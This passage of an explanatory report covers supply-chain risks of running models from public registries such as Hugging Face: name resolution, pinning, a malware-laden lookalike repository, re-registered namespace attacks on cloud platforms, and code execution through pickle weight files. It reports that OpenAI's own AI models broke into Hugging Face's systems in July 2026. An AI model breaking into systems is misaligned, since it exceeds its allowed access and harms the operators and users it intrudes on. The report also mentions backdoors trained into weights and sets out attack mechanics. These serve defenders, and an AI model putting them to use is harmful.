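# Supply-chain risks of using models and embeddings from public registries in production

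## What a team downloads when it uses a public model

A public registry is a website where anyone can publish a machine-learning model and anyone else can download it by name. Hugging Face is the dominant registry, and others include ModelScope and Ollama. Companies that have never trained a model use these sites much as programmers use free code libraries. They find a model that does the job, put its name in their own code and run it on their own data. An organisation that builds a product this way is an integrator. It downloads a repository, which is a folder of versioned files under one account and one model name. An artefact is any file in that folder that the product uses at run time.

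Most integrators know little about the people who uploaded these files, which end up inside programs that handle customer data. The supply-chain risk is that a file isn't what the integrator thought it was, because somebody tampered with it, published a lookalike or made a mistake. Some files can run code on the integrator's machines, and even those that can't can still change the output customers see. The danger depends on the file and where it sits in the system, so it helps to look at a specific system.

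### One email, from inbox to draft

A hypothetical company sells dishwashers and receives several thousand customer emails a week. It wants software to draft each reply based on how its staff solved similar cases in its archive of 200,000 closed cases. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. The company downloaded three models from Hugging Face for this, each with its own tokeniser.

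A customer, Ms Okafor, writes that her new dishwasher stops after ten minutes and shows the code E4. She includes her order number, address and phone number.

The first downloaded artefact to handle her email is a tokeniser, which turns text into the numbered pieces a model reads. It receives the email word for word, including the telephone number. An embedding model then turns the numbered pieces into a vector (a list of numbers), so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. The company uses a real embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, from the Qwen team at Alibaba Cloud. According to Qwen's model card, it has 0.6 billion parameters and produces vectors of up to 1,024 numbers. A developer loads it with one line of Python containing little more than its name.

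The usual measure of closeness between two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|). It is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. In the card's example, a question about the capital of China scores 0.76 against a sentence about Beijing and 0.14 against a sentence about gravity.

The card also recommends putting a short instruction in front of each query, and the repository's settings include one. In most of Qwen's tests, leaving out the instruction lowered retrieval performance by roughly 1 to 5%, so the company uses the one supplied. Ms Okafor's email therefore enters the model preceded by text that nobody at the company wrote.

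A vector database now compares the email's vector with those of the 200,000 past cases and returns the 50 nearest. This comparison uses no downloaded model, but the company built the index by running its entire archive through the same embedding model, so that model has processed every past case as well as every new email. The index also contains customer data, since it stores the text of each case beside its vector.

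The 50 hits go to a reranker, a model that scores how well each passage answers a query and reorders the passages. An embedding model processes the email and each past case separately, while a reranker processes each case together with the email. This is usually more accurate but slower, so the reranker gets only the 50 hits, not the whole archive. It handles Ms Okafor's email and the plain text of 50 other cases and passes on the best five.

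The language model runs last. It can only continue a text, so the chat template, a small program that comes with the model, combines the company's standing instructions, the five cases and the email into a single text, with markers showing where each part begins. The language model's tokeniser converts this text into numbers, the model produces new pieces one after another, and the tokeniser turns them back into words. An employee reads the draft, corrects it if necessary and sends it.

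Each model runs inside a process, meaning a running program with a user account on some machine. The process usually has rights that the model has no need of. Computing with weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model computes, takes memory and a processor and nothing else. In this company the processes can reach a good deal more:

| Process | Downloaded artefacts in it | Customer data it handles | What the process can reach |
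|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding service | Tokeniser, settings, embedding weights | Every new email and the whole case archive | Password for the case database, write access to the vector index, the internet |
| Reranking service | Tokeniser, settings, reranker weights | The email and 50 past cases | The same machine and user account as the embedding service, so the same files and credentials |
| Drafting service | Tokeniser, settings, chat template, language-model weights | The email, five past cases and the draft | Access token for the registry, the disk of the model server, the internal mail system, the internet |

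The last column reflects ordinary choices by the company. The embedding service has the database password because it adds newly closed cases to the index every night. The services have internet access because the libraries download missing model files when the program starts. Passwords and tokens often sit in environment variables, which any code in the process can read. Python doesn't isolate a program from its libraries or from the code those libraries load, so code that arrived with the reranker would run with all the reranking service's permissions.

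How much an attacker can reach through a harmful artefact depends on whether loading it runs code. If it does, the attacker can get at everything in the last column, including the full case database, even though the reranker only needed 50 cases at a time. If the artefact only alters what a model computes, the attacker gets no passwords, and the damage is a wrong case at the top of the list or a misleading sentence in a draft that the employee may not catch.

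### The files in a repository

Downloading a model usually means downloading several files. The repository for Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, takes up 1.52 GB, of which the weights are 1.5 GB, according to Qwen's file list. The main settings file, config.json, is 726 bytes. Embedding models tend to need a few more small files. One embedding model's repository, on the little-known account DeepMount00, includes modules.json (349 bytes), a folder for the pooling step that condenses the model's output into one vector, and a 59-byte settings file. It also contains a chat template, which embedding models ordinarily don't use and which is presumably left over from the language model it was based on.

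| File | What it holds | Data or instructions |
|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors or another weights file | The weights | Data in the safetensors format; either in the older pickle format, whose loading can run code |
| config.json | Architecture, layer sizes and other settings | Either: mostly values, but some entries select the code that runs |
| tokenizer.json | The vocabulary and the rules for splitting text | Data, though it determines what the model reads |
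| generation_config.json | Defaults for producing text, such as how much randomness to allow | Data |
| modules.json and related files | The processing stages of an embedding model, and stored query prompts | Either |
| chat_template.jinja | The program that assembles the conversation | Instructions |
| Python files | Code for model designs that the library does not include | Instructions |
| README.md, the model card | Description, limitations, licence, example code | Documentation, from which developers copy |

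In this table, "instructions" can mean instructions for the computer or for the model. A Python file contains instructions for the computer. A chat template contains those too, and often includes text for the language model, such as a default description of how it should behave, which the model reads as part of the conversation. The embedding model's stored query prompt is also an instruction to the model, although the library handles it as a string in a settings file.

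The entries marked "either" cause the most confusion. Most of a config.json is harmless, but the library uses it to decide which of its own classes to run, and in some repositories it also directs the library to Python files in the same folder. Those files are remote code, and libraries generally ask for the developer's permission before running them. Packaging can also mix the categories. GGUF, a format for running models locally, puts the weights, tokeniser and chat template into one file, so a team that believes it is downloading only the weights also receives a program, the chat template.

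No library executes the text of a model card, but the card can still affect how a model runs, because a developer in a hurry copies the loading code from it, along with whatever options that code enables.

### Who made what

At least five parties have a hand in the files that the dishwasher company runs, and one organisation can be several of them.

The original trainer computes the weights. For the embedding model that is Qwen, which built it on an earlier model of its own, Qwen3-0.6B-Base.

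Other people take a finished model and publish a changed version under their own account. Some only repackage it. Qdrant's *Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B ONNX* converts the same embedding model into a different file format for use with the company's own embedding software. One build stores the weights with less precision to save space. Qdrant also changed the maximum text length in tokenizer_config.json and the number of the padding token in config.json. Both changes look sensible, and Qdrant lists them in the model card. Another repackager could make such edits without disclosing them, and the integrator would then have to compare the files to find them. Mungert's *Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B GGUF Models* offers the model in GGUF format and names the exact version of the conversion program, which at least gives an integrator something to check. According to Qdrant's page, there are 252 such reduced-precision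 versions of the model. An integrator who searches for the model's name will find many of them next to the original.

Others fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. The result may be a full set of new weights or a small adapter, a file of extra weights that the library applies on top of the original. For example, gauravprasadgp's *qwen3-embedding_0.6B_lora* is a 9.19 MB adapter. To use it, a team needs the adapter from one account and the original model from another, and the combined model's behaviour depends on both.

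The registry stores and distributes the files. Anyone can upload a model, so its presence there is not an endorsement. Hugging Face offers malware scanning, access controls and a way for publishers to sign their changes. The registry itself can also be attacked. DW reported that OpenAI said in July 2026 that two of its AI models had broken into Hugging Face's data processing systems.

Library authors write the software that fetches a model by name and loads it. Hugging Face is also a library author, because it develops Transformers, the most common Python library for loading models. Library defaults matter a lot because they apply whenever a developer loads a model without setting any options.

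The integrator, at the end of the chain, is the only party that knows which customer data the model will process and which passwords it can access.

### How models differ from software packages

Programmers have dealt with this kind of chain for decades. A modern application contains hundreds of packages from public sites such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript), and attackers have learned to plant malicious packages there. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes the sharing of public models as increasingly similar to that ecosystem.

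Much does carry over. Models have names that others can imitate, and they have versions. Hugging Face stores each repository in Git, the version-control system most programmers use for source code. A saved set of changes is a commit, which Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* calls a "revision", and an integrator can fix a download to one exact commit (pinning). Versions matter because repositories keep changing after release. The history of Google's Gemma 4 repository, as Palo Alto Networks reproduces it in a security database, contains at least three separate corrections to the chat template, including to how it handles calls to outside tools. These are repairs by a reputable publisher, but they also change a program inside other companies' products while the model name stays the same.

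Models also have dependencies, although the records of them are worse. The embedding model needs version 4.51.0 or later of Transformers, and an older version may produce an error, which makes that dependency easy to notice. The dependency of one model on another is easier to miss. Repositories can record their base model in a metadata tag, but earlier research that Nguyen and colleagues review found that dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked. They trace the use of a sentiment classifier that a scanner had flagged because loading it could run code. They found references to it in 449 code repositories on GitHub and 82 web applications on Hugging Face. Other people had also fine-tuned 24 further models from it, some of which inherited the unsafe file format. A reference in code does not prove that anyone ran the model or that an attack took place. But a company using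 one of the fine-tuned models could have checked its name against a list of flagged models and found no match.

A team cannot review a model's weights by reading them, as it can with ordinary code. *Xet*, Hugging Face's documentation of its storage system, explains that the files in model repositories differ from code in being very large and binary, so a person cannot read them directly. The change list for one language-model upload, *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, shows the chat template as 331 lines of text, which a reviewer could read in an afternoon. It shows each weights file only as a three-line pointer containing a format label, a checksum (a short code computed from the file's contents) and a size. If someone replaces the weights, the reviewer sees a new checksum and perhaps a new size, but learns nothing about what the new weights do.

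Opening the file wouldn't help much either, because it contains hundreds of millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "recommend this product when the email mentions that word". The company can use a checksum to confirm that it is running the same weights as last month, and a signature to confirm who published them. But to find out how the model behaves on Ms Okafor's email, the company has to run it and look at the results.

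Software packages often contain unreadable files too, since many ship compiled programs, so they differ from models only in degree. But a compiled program has source code somewhere, and if the publisher releases it, others can compile it again and compare the results. Even without the source, analysts can translate the file back into instructions and follow them. Repeating a model's training would take a great deal of computing power and the original data, which most publishers don't release.

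Models are also harder to replace than software packages. When a package has a flaw, its maintainers change a few lines and users install the new version. If the dishwasher company loses confidence in its embedding model, it can download another in minutes, but vectors from different models are not comparable, so it would have to run all 200,000 archived cases through the new model before the search worked again. This is a reason to examine an embedding model carefully before processing the archive with it.

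### The size of Hugging Face and its sale to Nvidia

On 3 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia announced an agreement to buy the model registry Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. According to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, by Nvidia's chief executive (Huang, 2026), the registry has more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users, and over 200,000 companies use it to find, adapt and deploy AI. Hugging Face's undated documentation gives a figure of over 2 million models, probably because the page is older. Both figures include conversions, adapters and copies, which have their own repositories, so the number of independently trained models is lower.

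A single model can have a very wide reach. The page for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B showed about 7 million downloads in one month, while Qdrant's conversion of the same model showed 17. Download counts record requests for files, and one company's automated test system can generate thousands of requests, so the counts don't measure how many people use a model or how many machines are infected.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed. Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to a securities filing that Fortune (2026) cites. *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that this was still the target on 4 December. Regulators could stop the deal. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) says the US Justice Department is asking whether it would give Nvidia control of a key distribution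 point for AI and a way to hurt its rivals. Huang has promised that the registry will stay open to models from every developer and that nobody will need Nvidia hardware to use it. Nvidia says it is the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, with more than 500 models. If the sale goes through, one of the registry's biggest publishers will also run its scanning and set its rules.

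## How a model name leads to the files that arrive

One line of Python in the dishwasher company's embedding service names Qwen/Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. The part before the slash is a Hugging Face account, and the part after it is a repository the account owns. The line doesn't specify which files to download or which version of them. The library and the registry determine that each time the service starts, so the files may change even if the company's code doesn't.

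### From a line of code to a folder on disk

The library first turns the name into web addresses, one for each file it needs. According to Hugging Face's *Downloading files*, an address contains the account and model name, the word "resolve", a revision and a file name. The developer gave no revision, so the library uses main, the default branch. The request for the settings file goes to an address ending in Qwen/Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B/resolve/main/config.json.

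The registry looks up the account. Account names are unique, but the party that has the name now may not be the one that had it when the developer wrote the line. The registry then looks for the repository within the account. If the owner has renamed or transferred the repository, the registry forwards the request to the new address. If the owner has deleted it or made it private, the request fails with a "not found" error.

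Next, the registry finds the version that main refers to. Main is a Git branch, which is a label on one commit. When the owner uploads a change, Git creates a new commit and moves the label to it. The library downloads the latest version on main unless the developer requests another version, as Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* explains.

The files end up in a cache, a folder on the company's own disk. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* sets out its structure:

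- A small text file, refs/main, records the 40-character hash of the commit that main pointed to at the time of the download.
- The blobs folder holds the contents of the files, each under its own checksum. If two versions of a repository share the same weights, the disk holds them once.
- The snapshots folder has one subfolder per commit, where the files appear under their usual names as links to the stored contents.

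When the service restarts, the library looks up main again. If the label hasn't moved, the library uses the cached files. If it has, the library downloads whatever changed, adds a new snapshot and overwrites the hash in refs/main. The old files stay on disk, but the service no longer uses them.

The owner of the name has a say in nearly all of this:

| Step | What happens | What the owner can change |
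|---|---|---|
| Account lookup | The registry finds the account that has the name now | Rename or delete the account |
| Repository lookup | The registry finds the repository or forwards the request | Rename, transfer, hide or delete the repository |
| Choice of revision | The registry finds the commit that main points to | Move main by uploading a change; create and delete other branches and tags |
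| Download | The registry sends the files in that commit | Decide what goes into each new commit |
| Local cache | The library stores the files and records the hash | Nothing directly, but the next download by branch name updates the record |

According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, any organisation member with write rights can rename the organisation's repositories. Transferring a repository to another organisation requires administrator rights in the organisation that currently owns it. An attacker who steals a member's access token can do whatever the token allows, and to the registry those actions look the same as the member's own.

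### Branches and commit hashes

An integrator can take the choice of version away from the owner by pinning, which requires one more argument in the code:

```python
from huggingface_hub import snapshot_download

# Whatever main points to today
snapshot_download("example-lab/embedder")

# One exact commit (a real hash has 40 characters)
snapshot_download("example-lab/embedder", revision="a3f9...")
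```

Suppose the company tests this imaginary model in March and starts using it. The publisher later uploads a new tokeniser, and in April the company needs a second server to handle the volume of email.

| Date | Event | Servers that load main | Servers pinned to a3f9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The company tests the model and starts a server | a3f9 | a3f9 |
| 20 March | The publisher uploads a changed tokeniser, and main moves to b71c | a3f9, still in memory | a3f9 |
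| 2 April | The company starts a second server with an empty cache | a3f9 on the old server, b71c on the new one | a3f9 on both |

Without pinning, the company now has two servers that split the same email into different pieces and write the resulting vectors into the same index. Search gets worse for some customers, and engineers can't find the cause in the code because it is identical on both machines. This happens even when the publisher means well. If the publisher were malicious, the new server would be running the attacker's files while the old one still passed every test.

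A commit hash can't later refer to different files, because Git computes it from the commit's contents, including the checksums of its files. Changing a file produces a different hash. Hugging Face's download function accepts only the full hash, not the seven-character abbreviation that programmers often use.

The owner can delete a tag such as v1.0 and attach the same name to a different commit, so a tag does not permanently identify one set of files. The library also accepts the number of a pull request, which is a change somebody has proposed to the owner. A developer who copies such a number from a forum post may be running files the owner never accepted.

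Pinning keeps out fixes as well as attacks. A team that had pinned the original release of Gemma 4 would have missed Google's corrections to the chat template. Somebody has to test new versions periodically and update the pin.

It isn't clear how many integrators do this. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) measured how widely people used several of Hugging Face's protections but couldn't easily measure this one, because users choose a commit on their own machines.

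### The fake Privacy Filter

Pinning also works only if the team picked the right repository. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, as openai/privacy-filter. Within weeks, someone unaffiliated with OpenAI had published Open-OSS/privacy-filter.

The AI security company HiddenLayer found the fake on 7 May. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the publisher had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF. The main difference was in the instructions, which told users to download the repository and run a script from it. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. That step failed on Linux and macOS.

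HiddenLayer called this typosquatting, which usually means registering a misspelt version of a popular name, but nobody had to mistype anything here. The model name matched OpenAI's exactly, and the account name was a plausible one for OpenAI's open-source releases. A developer who searched for "privacy filter" and didn't know which account OpenAI uses had little reason to be suspicious.

The repository's popularity would have reassured such a developer further. It reached first place in Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated", and the names of the accounts that liked the repository support this. Of the 667 accounts, 657 followed one of two naming patterns: 504 used a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 used an adjective, a noun and four digits. The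 download figure does not measure how many machines were infected, since even a real download did no harm until somebody ran the script.

The same people had probably tried this before. HiddenLayer found six more repositories, uploaded on 24 April by the account anthfu, with a nearly identical script that fetched its commands from the same web address. Their names, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and several containing "Qwen", borrowed from well-known model families. Some accounts that had liked the fake Privacy Filter also followed anthfu.

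Hugging Face removed the fake after HiddenLayer reported it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Hugging Face had disabled access. Neither step deletes copies users have already downloaded. HiddenLayer told anyone who had run the script on Windows to treat the machine as fully compromised, wipe it and replace every password stored there.

Hugging Face marks an organisation as verified once it proves that it controls a particular web domain, which can help users tell a real account from a false one. In 2023, *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* put adoption at 3.19%. If adoption is still close to that, a missing mark is weak evidence that an account is false, since most honest publishers lack one too. It is more reliable to start from the publisher's own website and follow its link to the registry.

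### Look-alike names

Misspelt names are also a problem. Anyone can register an account name that isn't taken, and an account named qooqle-bert would be easy to mistake for google-bert, which publishes one of the most widely used language models.

In 2025, academic researchers published a count of such names on Hugging Face. They compared the names of 1,020,755 models with those of the 100 most downloaded and found 1,574 that looked like potentially malicious imitations. On closer examination, 10.4% of these (about 164) had suspicious and harmful characteristics. Of 127,011 organisation accounts, 302 had imitative names, and 4.8% of those (about 15) showed clear malicious intent. The researchers also compared 219,812 datasets with the 100 most popular and found 625 imitations. A sample suggested that 42.2% of these were deliberate impersonations.

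The 1,574 names are therefore ones that warranted a closer check, and roughly nine in ten gave no further cause for concern. Because the researchers compared models only with the top 100, they wouldn't have found an imitation of a less popular one, such as a specialised reranker that a few hundred companies use. A search for similar model names also isn't a natural way to catch Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which had the same model name as OpenAI's model and an account name that only loosely resembled OpenAI's.

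Malicious names are harder to detect automatically among models than among software packages because legitimate model names look so much alike. In a package registry, a name that differs from a popular one by a character or two is a warning sign. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of naming habits on Hugging Face, found that small changes to a model's name are conventional and tell users its size, version or file format. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B has hundreds of conversions, most of which presumably have names close to the original. A detector would be useless if it flagged all of them, but if it ignored them it would miss an attacker who followed the same convention.

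When published, that study could cite no cases of typosquatting with models and extrapolated from what had happened to software packages. Attackers have since exploited well-known model names with the fake Privacy Filter and the anthfu repositories.

### Names that change hands

A team can also choose the right repository, spell its name correctly and still download a stranger's files years later. When an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, the account name becomes available again. Anyone who registers it can create a repository with the old model name and upload new files. Every program that still uses the old name will then download the new files.

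Legit Security, a software security company, demonstrated a version of this in 2023 using accounts that had changed their names. Hugging Face forwards requests from an account's old name to its new one until somebody else registers the old name. Legit Security collected old model names from the Internet Archive, checked which of them now led somewhere else, and found tens of accounts whose former names were free. One of those names was sberbank-ai, the old name of ai-forever, whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. Again, this is not a count of machines at risk.

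According to The Information, Hugging Face replied that it already retired the old names of its most popular models and datasets automatically after a rename. The mechanism had missed sberbank-ai, and Hugging Face added that name to its blocklist by hand after Legit Security's report.

Two years later, researchers at Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, were still able to register abandoned names. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, distinguish between two situations that look quite different to the integrator:

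| | Owner deleted the account | Owner moved the model, then deleted the old account |
|---|---|---|
| What the old name does | Fails with a "not found" error (404) | Forwards to the new account (307) |
| What the integrator notices | Downloads stop working | Nothing |
| After an attacker registers the old name | Downloads work again, with the attacker's files | Forwarding ends, and the attacker's files arrive |

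Deletion at least warns the team, because the download fails, although an engineer who later sees it working again may not ask why. A transfer gives no warning, and it can happen in the course of normal housekeeping. Saraf and Balassiano give the example of a company that buys a competitor, moves the competitor's models to its own account and closes the old one.

They then tested the idea on two large cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI has a catalogue, Model Garden, from which customers can deploy Hugging Face models in a few steps. A green check mark shows that Google has verified that a model can run on the platform. The researchers found several models with a check mark whose original accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the account names, created a model with the matching name and added code that would connect back to their server. When they deployed the model through Vertex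 AI, they gained access to the environment it ran in, a dedicated container with limited reach into the rest of Google's cloud.

The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. The researchers obtained the permissions of the endpoint, which is the service a customer's programs call to use the model. They describe this as a first foothold in the customer's Azure environment. They removed their code from both repositories after the tests.

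These results matter for companies that believe they avoid public registries by buying from a cloud provider. A Vertex AI customer could have selected a model from Google's own catalogue without visiting Hugging Face, and the check mark meant only that the model would run. If the platform was looking up the name on the customer's behalf, the customer couldn't have fixed the problem by pinning a version in its own code, because whoever looks up the name has to pin the version.

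Outside the cloud platforms, Saraf and Balassiano searched GitHub for code that loads Hugging Face models. They found thousands of projects, some well known, containing names that anyone could register. The names appeared in main code, default settings, documentation and example notebooks. They also found several affected models on Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists. As with the flagged sentiment classifier, a name in code doesn't show that anyone still runs it. Legit Security and Unit 42 both demonstrated what an attacker could do, but neither report describes a criminal doing it.

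The problem also affects the small applications that people host on model registries. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) found nine websites that still embedded deleted applications whose names an attacker could effectively claim.

After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning its catalogue every day for models whose original accounts have disappeared. It marks these models "verification unsuccessful" and blocks their deployment. This is a sensible fix for deleted accounts, but it can miss a name that an attacker registers between two daily scans. Unit 42 also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but its report mentions no change by either. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* likewise mentions only Google's scans. Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed.

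An integrator can check its exposure quite easily by listing every model name in its code, including default values and example files, and looking up each one. If the registry forwards a name to a different account, the integrator should confirm that the move was genuine and put the new name in the code. If a name does not resolve, the integrator should remove it before someone else registers it.

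### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

So far the registry has returned the files that belong to the name. But an attacker inside the registry could in principle change those files, or the records that connect names to files, without the owner's involvement.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. Forlini (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used. Hugging Face was still investigating whether the breach had affected any partner or customer data. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind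 breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Integrators mainly need to know whether anyone altered the models. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. It made a stronger claim about its own software, saying it had verified that its published packages and container images (ready-made bundles of software) were clean. It could hardly have said the same of the models, because the site has millions of repositories, many with files too large for anyone to read. Still, altering a popular model would have left traces, because a new commit would appear in the repository's history and a replaced file would no longer match its checksum.

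An integrator that had kept its own copies could check the files itself instead of relying on the announcement. If the dishwasher company had downloaded its embedding model in June and recorded the checksums, it could download the same commit again after the breach and compare checksums. A match would show that the registry was still delivering the June files. A company that loaded main afresh on every start and kept no record could not make this check.

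Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and advised all users to review recent activity on their accounts and rotate their access tokens, which means cancelling the old ones and issuing new ones. These steps matter because anyone with a publisher's write token can upload a new commit and move main, and every integrator that follows main would then receive the change as an ordinary update from a trusted account. An integrator's token, like the one the dishwasher company's drafting service can read, is usually less powerful, but it may give access to the company's private models.

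### What pinning stops

Pinning protects against changes made after the team chose its commit. If the owner, or someone with the owner's stolen token, uploads a bad version to main, the team still loads the pinned commit. Even a repository that looks fine on the first day can change later, as the Mir2k models did days after their upload.

Pinning a commit hash also protects against re-registered names, and Legit Security quotes it as Hugging Face's official advice. The attacker's new repository has its own commits, so a request for the old hash fails. An attacker with a copy of the original repository could restore the old hash by uploading the complete history, but the hash would still lead to the original files. In both cases the worst outcome is a service that won't start. The same thing will happen if an honest owner deletes the repository, so pinning works best with a private mirror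 of the files the company has already approved.

A pin tells the registry which files to send, but the integrator still relies on the registry to send the right ones. To guard against a compromised registry, the integrator needs checksums it recorded earlier or a publisher's signature it can verify independently.

The pin also covers only the repository it names. Some models load code from a second repository, which needs its own pin. The script in the fake Privacy Filter fetched its commands from a public website, so the attacker could change what the script did without creating a new commit.

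A hash identifies a version but doesn't show whether it is safe. If a team first pins a model after an attacker has taken over its name, it will pin the attacker's version. Had the dishwasher company chosen Open-OSS/privacy-filter on 7 May and pinned it, every new machine would have received the same malicious script until Hugging Face took the repository down.

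## How opening a weights file can run code

Loading a weights file in the pickle format can run code without a separate script, whereas the fake Privacy Filter did no harm until somebody ran its script. If the dishwasher company's reranker were a pickle file containing malicious code, the ordinary line of Python that loads it would run that code, which could read the password for the case database.

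### Turning a model into a file

While a model is running, its weights are stored in memory as tables of numbers (tensors), alongside other Python objects that describe the model's structure. Serialization converts these objects into bytes that a program can store in a file or send, and deserialization rebuilds the objects from the bytes.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data-based formats from code-based ones. A data-based file stores values in fixed fields, and the loading program already has code to handle each field. A code-based file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, which the loading program executes.

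Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores them as instructions that run when the file is loaded. A malicious file can therefore run an attacker's code. Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011. Pickle can save almost any Python object, which lets a researcher store a whole model without designing a file format. PyTorch, the main library for building neural networks, uses it by default to save weights.

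### A pickle file, step by step

Python reads a pickle file with a small interpreter called the pickle machine. It runs the file's instructions one at a time and keeps intermediate results on a stack, where it adds and removes items at the top.

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* includes a harmless example. A program defines a class (a template for objects) with the name Data, creates one object from it, stores the text "42" in the object's only field and saves the object. The file is 62 bytes long. Apart from some bookkeeping, the machine does this when it loads the file:

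| Instructions | What the machine does | What is on the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Two text instructions | Adds the module name and the class name | "\_\_main\_\_", "Data" |
| STACK_GLOBAL | Removes both names and looks up the class | The class Data |
| EMPTY_TUPLE, NEWOBJ | Creates an object of that class, with no arguments | An empty Data object |
| EMPTY_DICT, two text instructions | Adds an empty table, a field name and a value | The object, an empty table, "important_stuff", "42" |
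| SETITEM | Puts the field and its value into the table | The object, the filled table |
| BUILD | Copies the table into the object | The finished object |
| STOP | Returns the object to the program | Nothing |

The file contains the class's name but not its code, so Python has to find the class in the code on the machine. To do so, it may import a module, which runs that module's code.

Another instruction, REDUCE, takes a function and its arguments from the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. Legitimate model files use it all the time, for instance to rebuild a tensor from its numbers and shape. But the pickle machine doesn't check whether a function is related to models, so a pickle can also call Python functions that start other programs, delete files or open network connections. A pickle can't define a new function, but it can contain code as text and call a built-in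 Python function to run it.

Testing the model doesn't help, because a team has to load a reranker before measuring its quality. By the time the dishwasher company sees the first relevance score, the machine has already carried out every instruction in the file. Harmful instructions can also leave the weights intact, so the reranker may still score very well.

### PyTorch's weights-only loading

PyTorch addresses this risk with weights-only loading, which keeps the pickle format but lets a file use only the functions and classes on a short list. The list covers what PyTorch needs to rebuild tensors and a few common containers. If the file refers to anything else, loading stops with an error. PyTorch introduced weights-only loading in 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6.

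The restriction also blocks some legitimate models. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered weights only as pickle. Of these, 219 (15.4%) had at least one file that used a name outside the permitted list. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month, though that figure does not measure how many machines were at risk. Many of the names outside the list belonged to ordinary libraries such as NumPy.

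A developer can add names to the list, but must judge whether each one is safe. Some library authors avoid the problem by turning the protection off inside their own code. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this because its models wouldn't load otherwise, and its users may never see the setting.

Teams that work with embeddings can more often use weights-only loading. In a later test by Kellas and colleagues, it worked for all the models tested from two embedding libraries, 76 for the popular sentence_transformers and 14 for FlagEmbedding. It blocked all 18 Flair models and all 51 models for YOLOv11, an image-recognition library. An embedding model that loads only with this protection off is therefore unusual, and a team should find out why before changing the setting.

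This protection has had serious flaws. In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a model file could run commands even when the developer had asked for weights-only loading, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in an open database of software vulnerabilities. The entry rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and version 2.6.0 fixed it.

A second flaw became public in January 2026. According to *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* from NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, a crafted file could corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code that way. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) attributes this to missing checks on the pickle instructions and on the description of the stored data. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the flaw. A company that upgraded to 2.6 after the first flaw but no further was still vulnerable to the second. The bug was in the code that processes the file, so a better permitted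 list wouldn't have helped.

### What safetensors removes

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a replacement for pickle. The first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of a header. The header is plain text in the JSON format and describes each tensor. Everything after the header is raw numbers. A file with one tiny tensor could have this header:

```json
{"scorer.weight": {"dtype": "F16", "shape": [2, 3], "data_offsets": [0, 12]}}
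```

This describes a table of two rows and three columns whose numbers take two bytes each. The table takes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 bytes, which matches the start and end positions in the last entry. The loader finds those bytes and reads them as numbers. The format has no instruction for looking up or calling a function, so an attacker cannot write a function call in it, and the loader needs no list of forbidden names.

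The program that reads the file could still have a bug, as PyTorch's did, so outside review is useful. Hugging Face reports that the security company Trail of Bits audited safetensors in a project with EleutherAI and Stability AI. Kellas and colleagues know of no dangerous operations in safetensors or GGUF, but a GGUF file also contains a chat template, which needs separate attention.

Safetensors doesn't make a model trustworthy. An attacker can train a backdoor into the weights and save them in valid safetensors files. The format also doesn't secure the tokeniser, the template or any Python files in the repository.

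Publishers who convert a model from pickle to another format often leave the pickle file next to the new one so that older programs can still load the model. The risk then depends on which file the integrator's library loads. Kellas and colleagues also found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file of training settings. An integrator that only wants to run the model doesn't need to download this file.

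If a model is available only as a pickle file, the team can convert it, but ordinary conversion begins by loading the pickle. Doing that on the production server would run the code the team wanted to avoid.

### How much of Hugging Face still uses pickle

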